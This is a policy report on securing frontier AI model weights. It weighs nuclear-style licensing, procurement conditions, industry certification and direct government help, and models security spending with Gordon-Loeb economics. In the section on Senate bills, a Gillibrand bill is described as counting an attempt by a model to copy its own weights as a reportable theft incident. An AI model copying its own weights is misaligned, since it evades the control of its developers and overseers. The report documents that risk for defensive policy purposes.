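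Security rules for nuclear plants start from a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. The public version describes a well-trained armed group, willing to die, with explosives, vehicle bombs and possibly help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the number of attackers and other details secret. It added cyberattacks in 2007. RAND's security levels also start from the attacker, and the NRC's rules show that a regulator can make such a description legally binding.

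However, regulators partly negotiate with industry over which threats companies must defend against. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had changed parts of a draft after the industry objected. It warned that the result could appear to be based on what companies thought they could afford to defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

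Under a separate NRC rule, owners need not design plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including foreign governments. Those attackers are at the top of RAND's scale for AI developers. A law that copied the nuclear rules exactly would therefore omit the hardest part of protecting weights, or leave it to the government.

At least every three years, a trained force stages mock attacks on each nuclear plant and tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission toughened its requirements after the attacks of September 2001, and the mock attackers have since succeeded in only a small share of exercises. These later results are less reassuring than they seem, because guards know weeks ahead that a test is coming, and for some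 years the mock attackers came from Wackenhut, a company that guarded nearly half of the plants.

Routine inspection has missed obvious problems too. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant, had received a written tip months earlier and passed it to the owner, who found nothing wrong. The operators' peer-review body also checks the plants.

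The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 cybersecurity rule requires "high assurance" that computers important to safety, security and emergency response can withstand the design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defend against. Each plant's owner identifies those computers and submits a protection plan to the commission for approval. Plants made the most urgent changes by the end of 2012, but many did not finish the rest until about 2017.

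The nuclear industry says it spent more than $2 billion on extra security in the years after 2001, or roughly $30 million a site. The NRC also charges each operating reactor about $5 million a year in fees, which the AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would earn in less than five hours. Getting a new design approved costs far more. NuScale spent over $500 million preparing its small reactor for NRC certification, and the technical review took three and a half years. By the time the NRC certified the design in 2023, NuScale was already seeking approval for a more powerful version. In 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, so some of the rules behind this record may not last.

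### Does the comparison hold?

Government approval before release is more practical because few companies develop frontier AI. Only six companies signed the September accord on AI, while the United States has about 94 nuclear reactors on some 54 sites. A regulator could easily keep inspectors at every frontier developer.

One argument against requiring approval is delay, since a review as long as NuScale's would outlast several generations of AI models. Advocates can answer that the regulator could license the company and its data centres, which change more slowly, rather than each model, and give itself a short deadline for checking new models. This would also protect better against theft, because a thief can copy a model's weights from the moment training begins, and approval just before release comes too late to prevent that. The closer parallel is the permit to build a reactor, so the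 regulator would check security before a large training run starts.

No such change would make software behave like a physical plant. The NRC can shut down a reactor by suspending its licence, but suspending a model's licence would only stop the developer from offering it, and anyone with a stolen copy could keep using it. Engineers also know in some detail how a reactor core can melt, while AI evaluators have to infer a model's dangers from tests. AISI's December result came from a test on an undefended network, so a licensing official would have had to guess how far it applied to a real network.

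Opponents also fear that officials would misuse the power to refuse. Conner has warned that a president could favour friendly companies under the unwritten licensing of 2026. A statute could reduce that danger by copying nuclear licensing procedure, which gives applicants published criteria, written reasons and a right to a hearing, but those protections take time. Refusing to approve a model because of its hacking ability would also delay attackers by only about half a year before open-weight models caught up. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, which need no American licence. The delay would still be useful if defenders spent it repairing their software.

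## The case for contract conditions and industry certification

A licensing law needs a majority in Congress and a president willing to sign it. A government agency can demand better security sooner by refusing to buy from developers that don't provide it. Developers can also bind themselves by setting up a body that audits its members and withdraws its certificate from those that fail. Neither arrangement binds a company that stays out, so their effect depends largely on what a company would lose by not taking part.

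### Security as a condition of sale

The government has reasons to set security conditions in its contracts whether or not it wants to regulate the industry. If someone tampers with a model during development, an intelligence analyst who uses it later may get false answers. The conditions may also protect people outside government, because a developer often sells much the same model to everyone. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that purchasing rules give vendors a commercial incentive to make security part of the design.

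RAND's purchasing scheme, which Mitch and colleagues call SecureAI, would extend FedRAMP, the programme that has vetted cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. Some frontier models already reach agencies through approved clouds, but their developers need not apply the full set of controls to the machines on which they build the models. SecureAI would cover development too, at three levels:

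| Level | Government data involved | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal or financial records, such as personnel files | Equivalent of SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | National security data, such as law-enforcement or critical-infrastructure records | Equivalent of SL4 |
| High | Secret and top-secret data, as in intelligence analysis and military decisions | Equivalent of SL5 |

A new FedRAMP office would assign the level. The developer would choose an accredited outside assessor to test its security and submit a security plan. An authorisation might last two years. During that time, the developer would scan for flaws, report incidents and undergo periodic audits, and any major change to the model would require a new assessment. If the developer failed to fix a problem, the office could bar it from new federal work or revoke the authorisation.

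The levels depend on the sensitivity of the government's data, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a stolen model would be. A frontier model that sorts personnel files would need SL3 at most, even if a thief could use its weights to attack a power company. The High level is too strict, since it requires SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The High level, read literally, would probably have ruled out all eight.

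SecureAI would need only a memorandum from the White House budget office and a new clause in federal purchasing rules, not a new statute. But a later memorandum could abolish SecureAI. In January 2026, the budget office rescinded the 2022 memorandum on secure software that Mitch and colleagues had planned to build on.

### What the defence acts require

Congress has already ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires and to make contractors follow it. The order is in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The NDAA is the annual defence policy law, and it attracts many other proposals because it rarely fails to pass.

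The section, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers theft, tampering, poisoned data and insider threats, and applies to companies that develop, store or host a system. It names model weights, source code and training data among the things to protect. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. No other American law in force sets as high a standard for the weights of commercial models.

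The framework has two large gaps, though. It covers only systems that the department has acquired, so a developer's newest model, which a thief might want most, may not be covered until the department buys it. Congress also set no deadline for the framework itself, only for a status report, which was due on 16 June 2026 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that security will take priority, because Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in his AI strategy of January 2026 that "speed wins". President Trump also favored speed in his memorandum of 5 June, which gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

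The Pentagon is supposed to build the framework on existing rules where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' security. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that in September officials were still working through contractors' comments on how to reform CMMC. According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, some contractors accepted earlier defence clauses without investing enough to understand or meet them, while companies that invested early gained an advantage over competitors.

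Other parts of the 2026 act deal with AI security more narrowly. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The ban shows how easily a buyer can exclude a supplier, but it depends on the supplier's nationality or foreign control, so improving its security doesn't exempt a company.

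The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next National Defense Authorization Act on 8 December. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme for software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems. In May, a House subcommittee had proposed a wider programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for people who report in good faith. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), warned that this proposal might make developers more hesitant to share unfinished models with the Pentagon.

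Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want stricter reporting from the largest suppliers. Their October bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their weights, report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. Companies would have to report a theft even if no one was hurt, unlike in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier Gillibrand bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), also counts credible evidence of an attempted theft as an incident, including an attempt by a model to copy its own weights. However, the security guidance in the October bill would be voluntary.

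Civilian agencies have weaker rules. The budget office's 2025 memorandum on buying AI deals mainly with performance, data rights and dependence on a single vendor, and it does not require any specific level of protection for model weights.

### What happened with FedRAMP

FedRAMP was meant to let a cloud company pass one security review and sell to every agency. The Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that agencies' use of the programme had more than doubled in two years, from 390 authorisations to 926. But 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed did not always use it. One agency had 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 had 157 between them. The budget office required agencies to use the programme but did not monitor whether they did.

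Delay was one reason to bypass authorisation, which often took more than a year. In a later review, companies and agencies put the cost of an authorisation at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. An official who needs a service this month has little reason to wait if nobody penalises agencies for using it without authorisation. The temptation would also be strong with AI, because a year's wait could leave an agency several models behind.

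The programme has since become much faster. A redesign in 2025 replaced much of the paperwork with automated checks, and that summer the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, reported an average review time of about five weeks. The agency then began prioritising AI services. This weakens the old complaint about delays, but automated checks work best for things that software can inspect, such as encryption settings. They are much less useful for judging whether an employee might sell the weights, which matters a great deal at SL4 and SL5.

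### A consortium that can expel its members

Mitch and colleagues propose an industry consortium called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Developers and security experts would sit on its committees alongside non-voting government liaisons. One committee would write the standard, another would accredit auditors, and a third would decide who passed. A neutral panel would hear appeals.

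Joining the consortium would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rules. Each member would register its models, assess its own security and then undergo an outside audit. The consortium would list certified models in a public register. A member with a security gap would get a deadline to fix it. If the member missed the deadline, the consortium could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violation.

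Like a voluntary code, a consortium could draw on developers' expertise and adapt quickly, and engineers may take its standard more seriously if their colleagues helped to write it. Companies may also police each other if they expect one member's scandal to damage them all. But members would be judging their competitors, and a consortium that published failures would give a company with weak security a good reason not to join. If the consortium set an easy standard to attract members, its certificate would be little evidence that a company's systems were secure.

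No such consortium exists. The nearest candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined a year later. It publishes recommended practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it does not certify their security. Mitch and colleagues think it could take on a larger role, and serving as the link between the September accord's signatories and the White House task force may lead it to do so.

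### Payment cards: rules enforced through contracts

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that applies to millions of businesses. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The card companies' rules bind the banks that process card payments, and those banks bind shops by contract. A bank can pass fines on to a shop or stop it from taking cards, and losing card payments would ruin many shops.

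The card companies have used this power. After a 2005 breach exposed up to 40 million accounts at CardSystems, a payment processor, Visa and American Express said they would stop letting it handle their cards, and within months its owners agreed to sell the business. Card companies and banks also have a financial reason to care about security, because they bear much of the cost of card fraud.

Mitch and colleagues write that PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, depends on powers that government authorised, as do the industry standards for the power grid. This description fits the power grid standards better. A few states, including Nevada, have written PCI DSS into law, but most of the pressure to comply with it comes from contracts.

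Exclusion improves security only if inspections find the flaws, and PCI DSS inspections have been poor. Online shops commonly need a quarterly scan from a council-approved vendor. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested six of these scanners for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), using a mock online shop in which they could switch 35 security flaws on and off. None of the six fully followed the council's guidelines, and vendors certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification.

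A shop chooses and pays its scanning vendor, so a strict vendor risks losing customers. Both of RAND's designs could have the same problem, and SecureAI explicitly lets the developer pick its assessor. Accreditation helps only if the accrediting body tests the assessors, for instance by planting flaws for them to find, as Rahaman and colleagues did.

Even a certificate that was accurate when issued can go out of date. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 27.9 per cent of those it checked in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between their yearly assessments. The payment processor Heartland had a valid certificate when intruders stole data on roughly 130 million cards in 2008. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and restored it within about two months. Withdrawing a certificate after a theft may frighten other companies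 into improving, but it comes too late to prevent that theft.

### Nuclear operators: peers with a regulator behind them

In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator of a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years, and the institute grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, to embarrass poor operators in front of their peers.

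Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer requires membership of the institute and considers its grades when setting premiums. Federal law also gives operators a direct financial interest in their competitors' safety by making them share the cost of a major accident. An owner may owe more than $150 million per reactor for a disaster at another company's plant.

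Reactors ran at about 56 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The institute deserves some of the credit, but these figures don't show how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and better operators bought up weaker plants.

The Peach Bottom plant gives clearer evidence of how the two bodies worked together. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect until the NRC closed it in 1987. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO knew about the problems early, but it needed a regulator with the power to shut the plant to make its criticism effective.

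### Who could shut out an AI developer?

The card companies could put a shop out of business and the NRC could close a reactor, but a frontier AI consortium would have no such power over developers. However, any government buyer, insurer or cloud provider could require developers to hold a certificate before offering them contracts, insurance or computing power.

Government buyers have the clearest right to refuse, but they offer the big developers fairly little money. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in the full $200 million in about a week. The company might give up the contract if a condition cost more than the contract was worth, or delayed a commercial product by a month.

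The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of pressure from contract conditions. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on certain military and surveillance uses of its models, and the Pentagon left it out of the May agreements. According to Vincent, the dispute was still going on in October, and Anthropic was still releasing frontier models. A security standard would be easier to accept than a demand that a company considers wrong, so other developers might agree to one sooner. Buyers would have more leverage if federal agencies, states and large companies all asked for the same certificate.

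Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, and some new firms already link insurance for AI products to an audit. So far, though, established insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have few past claims to use in setting prices. No federal law requires a frontier developer to carry insurance, so a well-funded company can do without it. Insurance restricts who can run a nuclear reactor largely because the law requires reactor owners to buy it.

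Cloud providers are better placed to require certification. A developer that rents its computers can't train a frontier model without them, so they could demand a certificate before a large training run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell other companies' models to business customers, which gives them more leverage. But Google would be judging competitors of its own Gemini models, Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers they would have to police, and Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own. A provider would also bear little of the harm from a stolen model, whereas card companies lose money to fraud.

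The remaining option is for a regulator to oversee private inspectors. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a version of this in 2019, called "regulatory markets". The government would set the required results, license private bodies to oversee companies, and make every company choose one. California's SB 813 and several of the federal bills build on the related idea of independent verification organisations. This approach keeps much of the expertise and speed of an industry scheme, and developers could not opt out if the law required them to have a verifier. Developers would still prefer lenient verifiers, as online shops may prefer lenient scanners, so the government would need to test the verifiers itself and revoke the licences of those that missed obvious flaws.

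## The case for public funding and direct government help

A contract condition or a certificate gives a developer a reason to protect its models, but not the means to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Supporters of direct help argue that no private company can do that alone, so the state has to provide part of the defence. A government could offer this help alongside a statutory standard or instead of one.

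### What a company cannot buy

The draft SL5 standard assumes that a top attacker could spend up to $1 billion. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could in principle match that, so money is only part of the problem. A state can also threaten an employee's family, tamper with equipment on its way to a data centre and use software flaws that nobody else has found, and its agents have little fear of arrest. The developer can't lawfully intercept the attackers' messages or search intelligence files for a job applicant's name. Google already had a strong security team when hackers in China broke into its systems in 2009. According to press reports at the time, it turned to the NSA for help.

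CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state. It warns that even developing the option to protect some weights from such attackers could take years, because a heavily used model has to answer requests from strangers. It therefore wants the NSA and CAISI to start exploring ways to help without waiting for Congress to regulate.

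Private companies sometimes find attacks that governments miss. Russian hackers spent months inside the networks of several US federal agencies in 2020 before FireEye, a private security company, uncovered the operation. The case for direct government help is strongest where the state has something that no company can buy, such as intercepted messages or the power to search certain records.

Mitch and colleagues describe most of the help below but don't estimate its cost, so the sums in the last column come from comparable programmes or proposals.

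| Help | Who could supply it | What the law lacks | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | NSA, FBI, CISA | Lasting protection for companies that share | Free to defence contractors |
| Penetration tests | NSA, CISA, military teams | Little, since agencies already test some private companies on request | Free to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Staff vetting | The Pentagon agency that investigates applicants for security clearances | Authority for checks that don't lead to a clearance | $5,000 to $6,000 for a top-secret investigation; about $125 for a port worker's five-year card |
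| Hardware research | DARPA, its intelligence counterpart IARPA, national laboratories | Money from Congress | $3.2 billion for Intel to make chips securely for the Pentagon |
| Secure data centres | Energy Department, Pentagon | Money from Congress | $600 million for the CIA's ten-year cloud contract of 2013 |
| Shared standards | NIST, including CAISI | Nothing | $84 million a year, proposed for all of CAISI's work |

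### Threat intelligence

Tactical threat intelligence is technical detail for immediate use, such as the address of a server that attackers control. Operational intelligence describes a campaign and its methods, and strategic intelligence helps executives understand which states want their company's model weights and how hard those states are trying to get them. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that agencies share too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. The complaint matters because a server's address may help block one intrusion, while evidence that a state has made a developer a priority target could justify moving from SL3 to SL4.

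Much of this material is secret. An agency can clear a few company employees to read it, but they must do so in a guarded room and may not tell uncleared colleagues what they learned. The agency can also write a "tearline", a version that leaves out how it got the information. In an example from Mitch and colleagues, intelligence officers write a tearline about a phishing campaign against AI companies, and one lead agency passes it on. The companies search their systems and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names from the findings, shares the findings with the intelligence services, and sends further details to any company that found traces of the campaign.

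That exchange needs a single point of contact, and interviewees found the number of agencies confusing. CAISI already works with developers, but the NSA and CISA may be better suited to handling intelligence. Rosen and Covino would instead have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, combine the information.

Sharing more threat intelligence doesn't necessarily improve security. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of organisations that used threat intelligence, in which no more than 18 per cent of respondents named a government programme as their main source. A security team can also receive more warnings than it has time to read.

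### Penetration tests by government teams

Large developers already pay staff or contractors to attack their systems. A government team can also draw on classified reports about how particular states operate, and it can spend longer on each test. CISA's team once spent eight months on one federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. A patient intruder may wait weeks between steps, and a short test wouldn't show whether the defenders would notice.

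The teams are short of staff, and CISA lost some of its testers to government cost-cutting in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let in officials who could see trade secrets or find weaknesses that lead to further scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with "purple teaming", in which the attackers work openly beside the company's defenders and show them each step. This test is less realistic, but it lets the two sides build some trust first.

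### Vetting staff

The government could vet employees in sensitive roles in three ways:

- A full security clearance brings a background investigation and continuous checks afterwards, but only US citizens can get one.
- A tailored investigation, for instance into links with foreign intelligence services, could cover foreign nationals and leave the hiring decision to the company. The government would need new legal authority for it.
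- A database check would give the company a simple pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to run such checks against the terrorist watchlist, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

A large developer could easily afford top-secret investigations for its staff. At $5,500 each, investigating 500 employees would cost $2.75 million, or about two and a half hours of revenue for the company with $10 billion a year. Delay and lost talent would be bigger problems, because the agency that investigates applicants has a backlog and AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad. Checks for espionage and terrorism may also miss an employee who is careless or wants money.

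### Hardware, data centres and standards

Confidential computing protects a model while it runs. The chip keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected area, so even someone who administers the machine can't read them. The owner releases the decryption key only after checking a signed report from the chip showing that it is running approved software. Recent AI chips support this, but in 2025 Mitch and colleagues found that nobody had used it at the scale frontier models need. They also proposed enlarging hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that companies use to guard encryption keys, so that one could protect a whole frontier model.

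Public money makes sense for this research because the results would help every developer, and each has a reason to let a rival pay for it. The Pentagon could also be the first customer for a prototype. Rosen and Covino propose a small pilot that would run a model under advanced protections to find out whether the protections work and what they cost. The pilot should come before any law that requires those protections.

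The American government has long paid for secure computing for its own use. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for federal customers, including secret and top-secret facilities. A government can therefore get secure data centres built by being a reliable customer. But a classified network protects only the copy of a model that is on it, and the developer may keep another copy in a less secure building where it trains the next version.

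Shared standards are the cheapest help a government can give. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found several measures that none of the five covered in detail. These include limits on a model's output, monitoring of access to weights and vetting of investors. NIST could write the missing guidance, but its drafting process may be too slow for AI. It has begun a pilot to produce early drafts quickly, but it might then recommend a method before engineers know whether it works.

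### What governments have begun

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, contains the most explicit American offer of help. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting and research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Agencies may also strengthen data centres and give developers technical support like that for defence contractors. These measures are close to those RAND listed the year before.

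The memorandum also called for a plan, due within 90 days, for high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI. These would serve the military and intelligence agencies, so they wouldn't directly protect a company's own training runs. Trump didn't specify an amount of money for any of this and made it all subject to funding from Congress.

The NSA runs its part through the AI Security Center, which it founded in 2023 and has since renamed the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The centre's stated purpose is to secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors, so a developer without a defence contract didn't clearly qualify before the memorandum. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the NSA's wider collaboration centre had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming a few partnerships with AI companies. On 8 December 2026 the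 agency said it was working with the laboratories to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which it said were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency didn't say what the work had achieved.

Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI in biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends the £120 million over the same four years, its planned budget for those years will rise by half. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*,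 reported a further £130 million for cyber defence.

At that month's exchange rate, the original £60 million a year was worth about $80 million, close to the $84 million that Rosen and Covino want for CAISI. But the UK institute mostly tests models and studies their risks. Its £5 million fund for outside research can support at least 25 projects, but the limit of £200,000 per project is too low for prototype hardware. Neither government appears to have published a budget for protecting private developers' weights.

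### Making it safe to share

A company that tells officials or competitors about an attack could face a customer lawsuit over the data it disclosed, or an antitrust complaint for sharing information with a rival. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share technical signs of an attack or methods of defence, if they first remove personal information. It protects them from liability for sharing, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and exempts the material from disclosure under public-records laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Regulators may not use what a company shares with the federal government in enforcement actions against it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

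The act doesn't specifically address AI, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers distillation, for example. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would like Congress to update them, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

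Congress has struggled even to keep the act in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026. Later extensions ran to 30 September and then to 11 December. By late November it had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House members introduced a stopgap spending bill on 8 December that would extend it again.

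A long renewal has support in both parties, and two Senate bills would extend the act to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked them because he wants a provision against government pressure on social media companies. Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing by October, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting. That matters for AI developers, many of which are new to such exchanges. Legal protection alone may not be enough. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, says sharing with the Department of Homeland Security is at an all-time low. Companies still worried about liability, received little in return and had to sort through too much low-value information.

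Companies also share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which industries set up for their members. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. In February 2026, a CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper from the information-technology industry's centre, argues for using existing centres instead. The centre has an institutional interest in this, but Mitch and colleagues also suggest creating a special group for AI developers inside it, which could avoid building a new body that nobody uses.

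### Objections to government help

Frontier developers are rich enough to buy ordinary safeguards such as locks, encryption and night staff, so taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for them. That objection is weaker for intelligence and vetting, which have no private equivalent, and the government could charge developers for those, as it charges reactor owners for inspections. It could also ask for something in return for its help. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in awards to Intel, including the $3.2 billion for secure chipmaking, into a stake of about 10 per cent. For an AI developer, a binding commitment to reach a particular security level might be fairer than an equity stake.

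Another worry is that the government would collect secrets in one place and fail to protect them. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A vetting programme for AI engineers would add details of their debts, relatives and foreign contacts to such files, which could help foreign intelligence services recruit them. Officials could reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's premises and keeping no copies. Trump's memorandum may increase it, since it directs agencies to set up exchanges of data and models across several secure networks, and every extra copy of a model needs its own protection.

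Dependence on intelligence agencies is harder to avoid. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) reported that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models, in a system "like a secret regulatory regime". After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, the administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The NSA denies slowing technology down. VandeHei considers its involvement "smart, proactive thinking", and the fear of theft was reasonable. But a company that relies on the agency for warnings and vetting will find it hard to refuse such a request, and outsiders can't judge whether the request was justified.

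A civilian agency could be the companies' main contact and publish general rules for government help. That would make the relationship more open but wouldn't remove the dependence. According to VandeHei, no other federal agency has the staff and skills to test the best models.

Finally, a developer can decline voluntary help. Published standards and unrequested warnings can still do some good. In 2023 CISA issued more than 1,200 warnings to organisations in the early stages of a ransomware attack. But penetration tests and staff vetting need the company's consent. A statute could make an unwilling company accept the tests, as RAND's model would for the highest tier.

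## Do AI companies protect their systems well enough unprompted?

Whether a law should require developers to secure their models depends partly on how well they would protect them without one. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect a company to guard a model that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Supporters of a statute reply that the company will protect the model only as far as its own losses would justify.

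### What a company has reason to spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published a model of how much a company should spend on security. The company's expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by what the breach would cost it. Spending on security lowers that probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company does best to stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

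Suppose that spending cuts the probability at a steady rate k, to v × e^(−kz). This is one of the two classes of breach function that Gordon and Loeb analysed. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then

z / vL = ln(x) / x, where x = k × vL.

The value of x rises as security becomes cheaper relative to the loss. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when x is about 2.7. Above that, the share falls because security works so well that the company needs less of it. If x is below 1, security costs more than it saves, and the company should buy none. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for their other class of function.

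In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending to include the harm that a company's breach does to other people. In the extended model, the most that is worth spending from society's point of view is about 37 per cent of everyone's expected loss, but the company still has a financial reason to count only its own share of that loss. The Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private companies may fall into "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity because some of the harm falls on outsiders.

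As an invented example, take a developer with a 10 per cent chance of a breach that would cost it $2 billion, or $20 billion if one counts the harm to everyone:

| | Counting the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Ceiling on spending | $74 million | $740 million |
| Best spending if each $51 million halves the risk | $74 million | $243 million |
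| Chance of a breach that remains | 3.7% | 0.37% |
| Best spending if each $150 million halves the risk | Nothing | $481 million |
| Chance of a breach that remains | 10% | 1.1% |

In the model, when security is cheap, the developer spends $74 million on it and leaves a 3.7 per cent chance of a $20 billion disaster. Spending another $169 million would cut the expected harm from about $740 million to $74 million, but most of the benefit would go to other people. When security is expensive, the developer has no financial reason to buy any. Defending against criminals is closer to the cheap case and defending against states is closer to the expensive one, so the model predicts that companies will defend against criminals and put off defending against states.

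The 37 per cent figure doesn't always hold. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed breach functions for which a company should spend half its expected loss or more. The model also covers only a single period and assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the defences. If attackers move on to the weakest company, each company may spend too much, because part of its spending only diverts attacks to its rivals. The assumption that returns on security spending are smooth is also doubtful for AI, since a network that is isolated except for one forgotten connection may be little safer than an ordinary one. Nobody knows how likely a state is to steal a frontier model, or what it would do with one.

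### Promises to governments

The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. One of the eight commitments was to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements between them.

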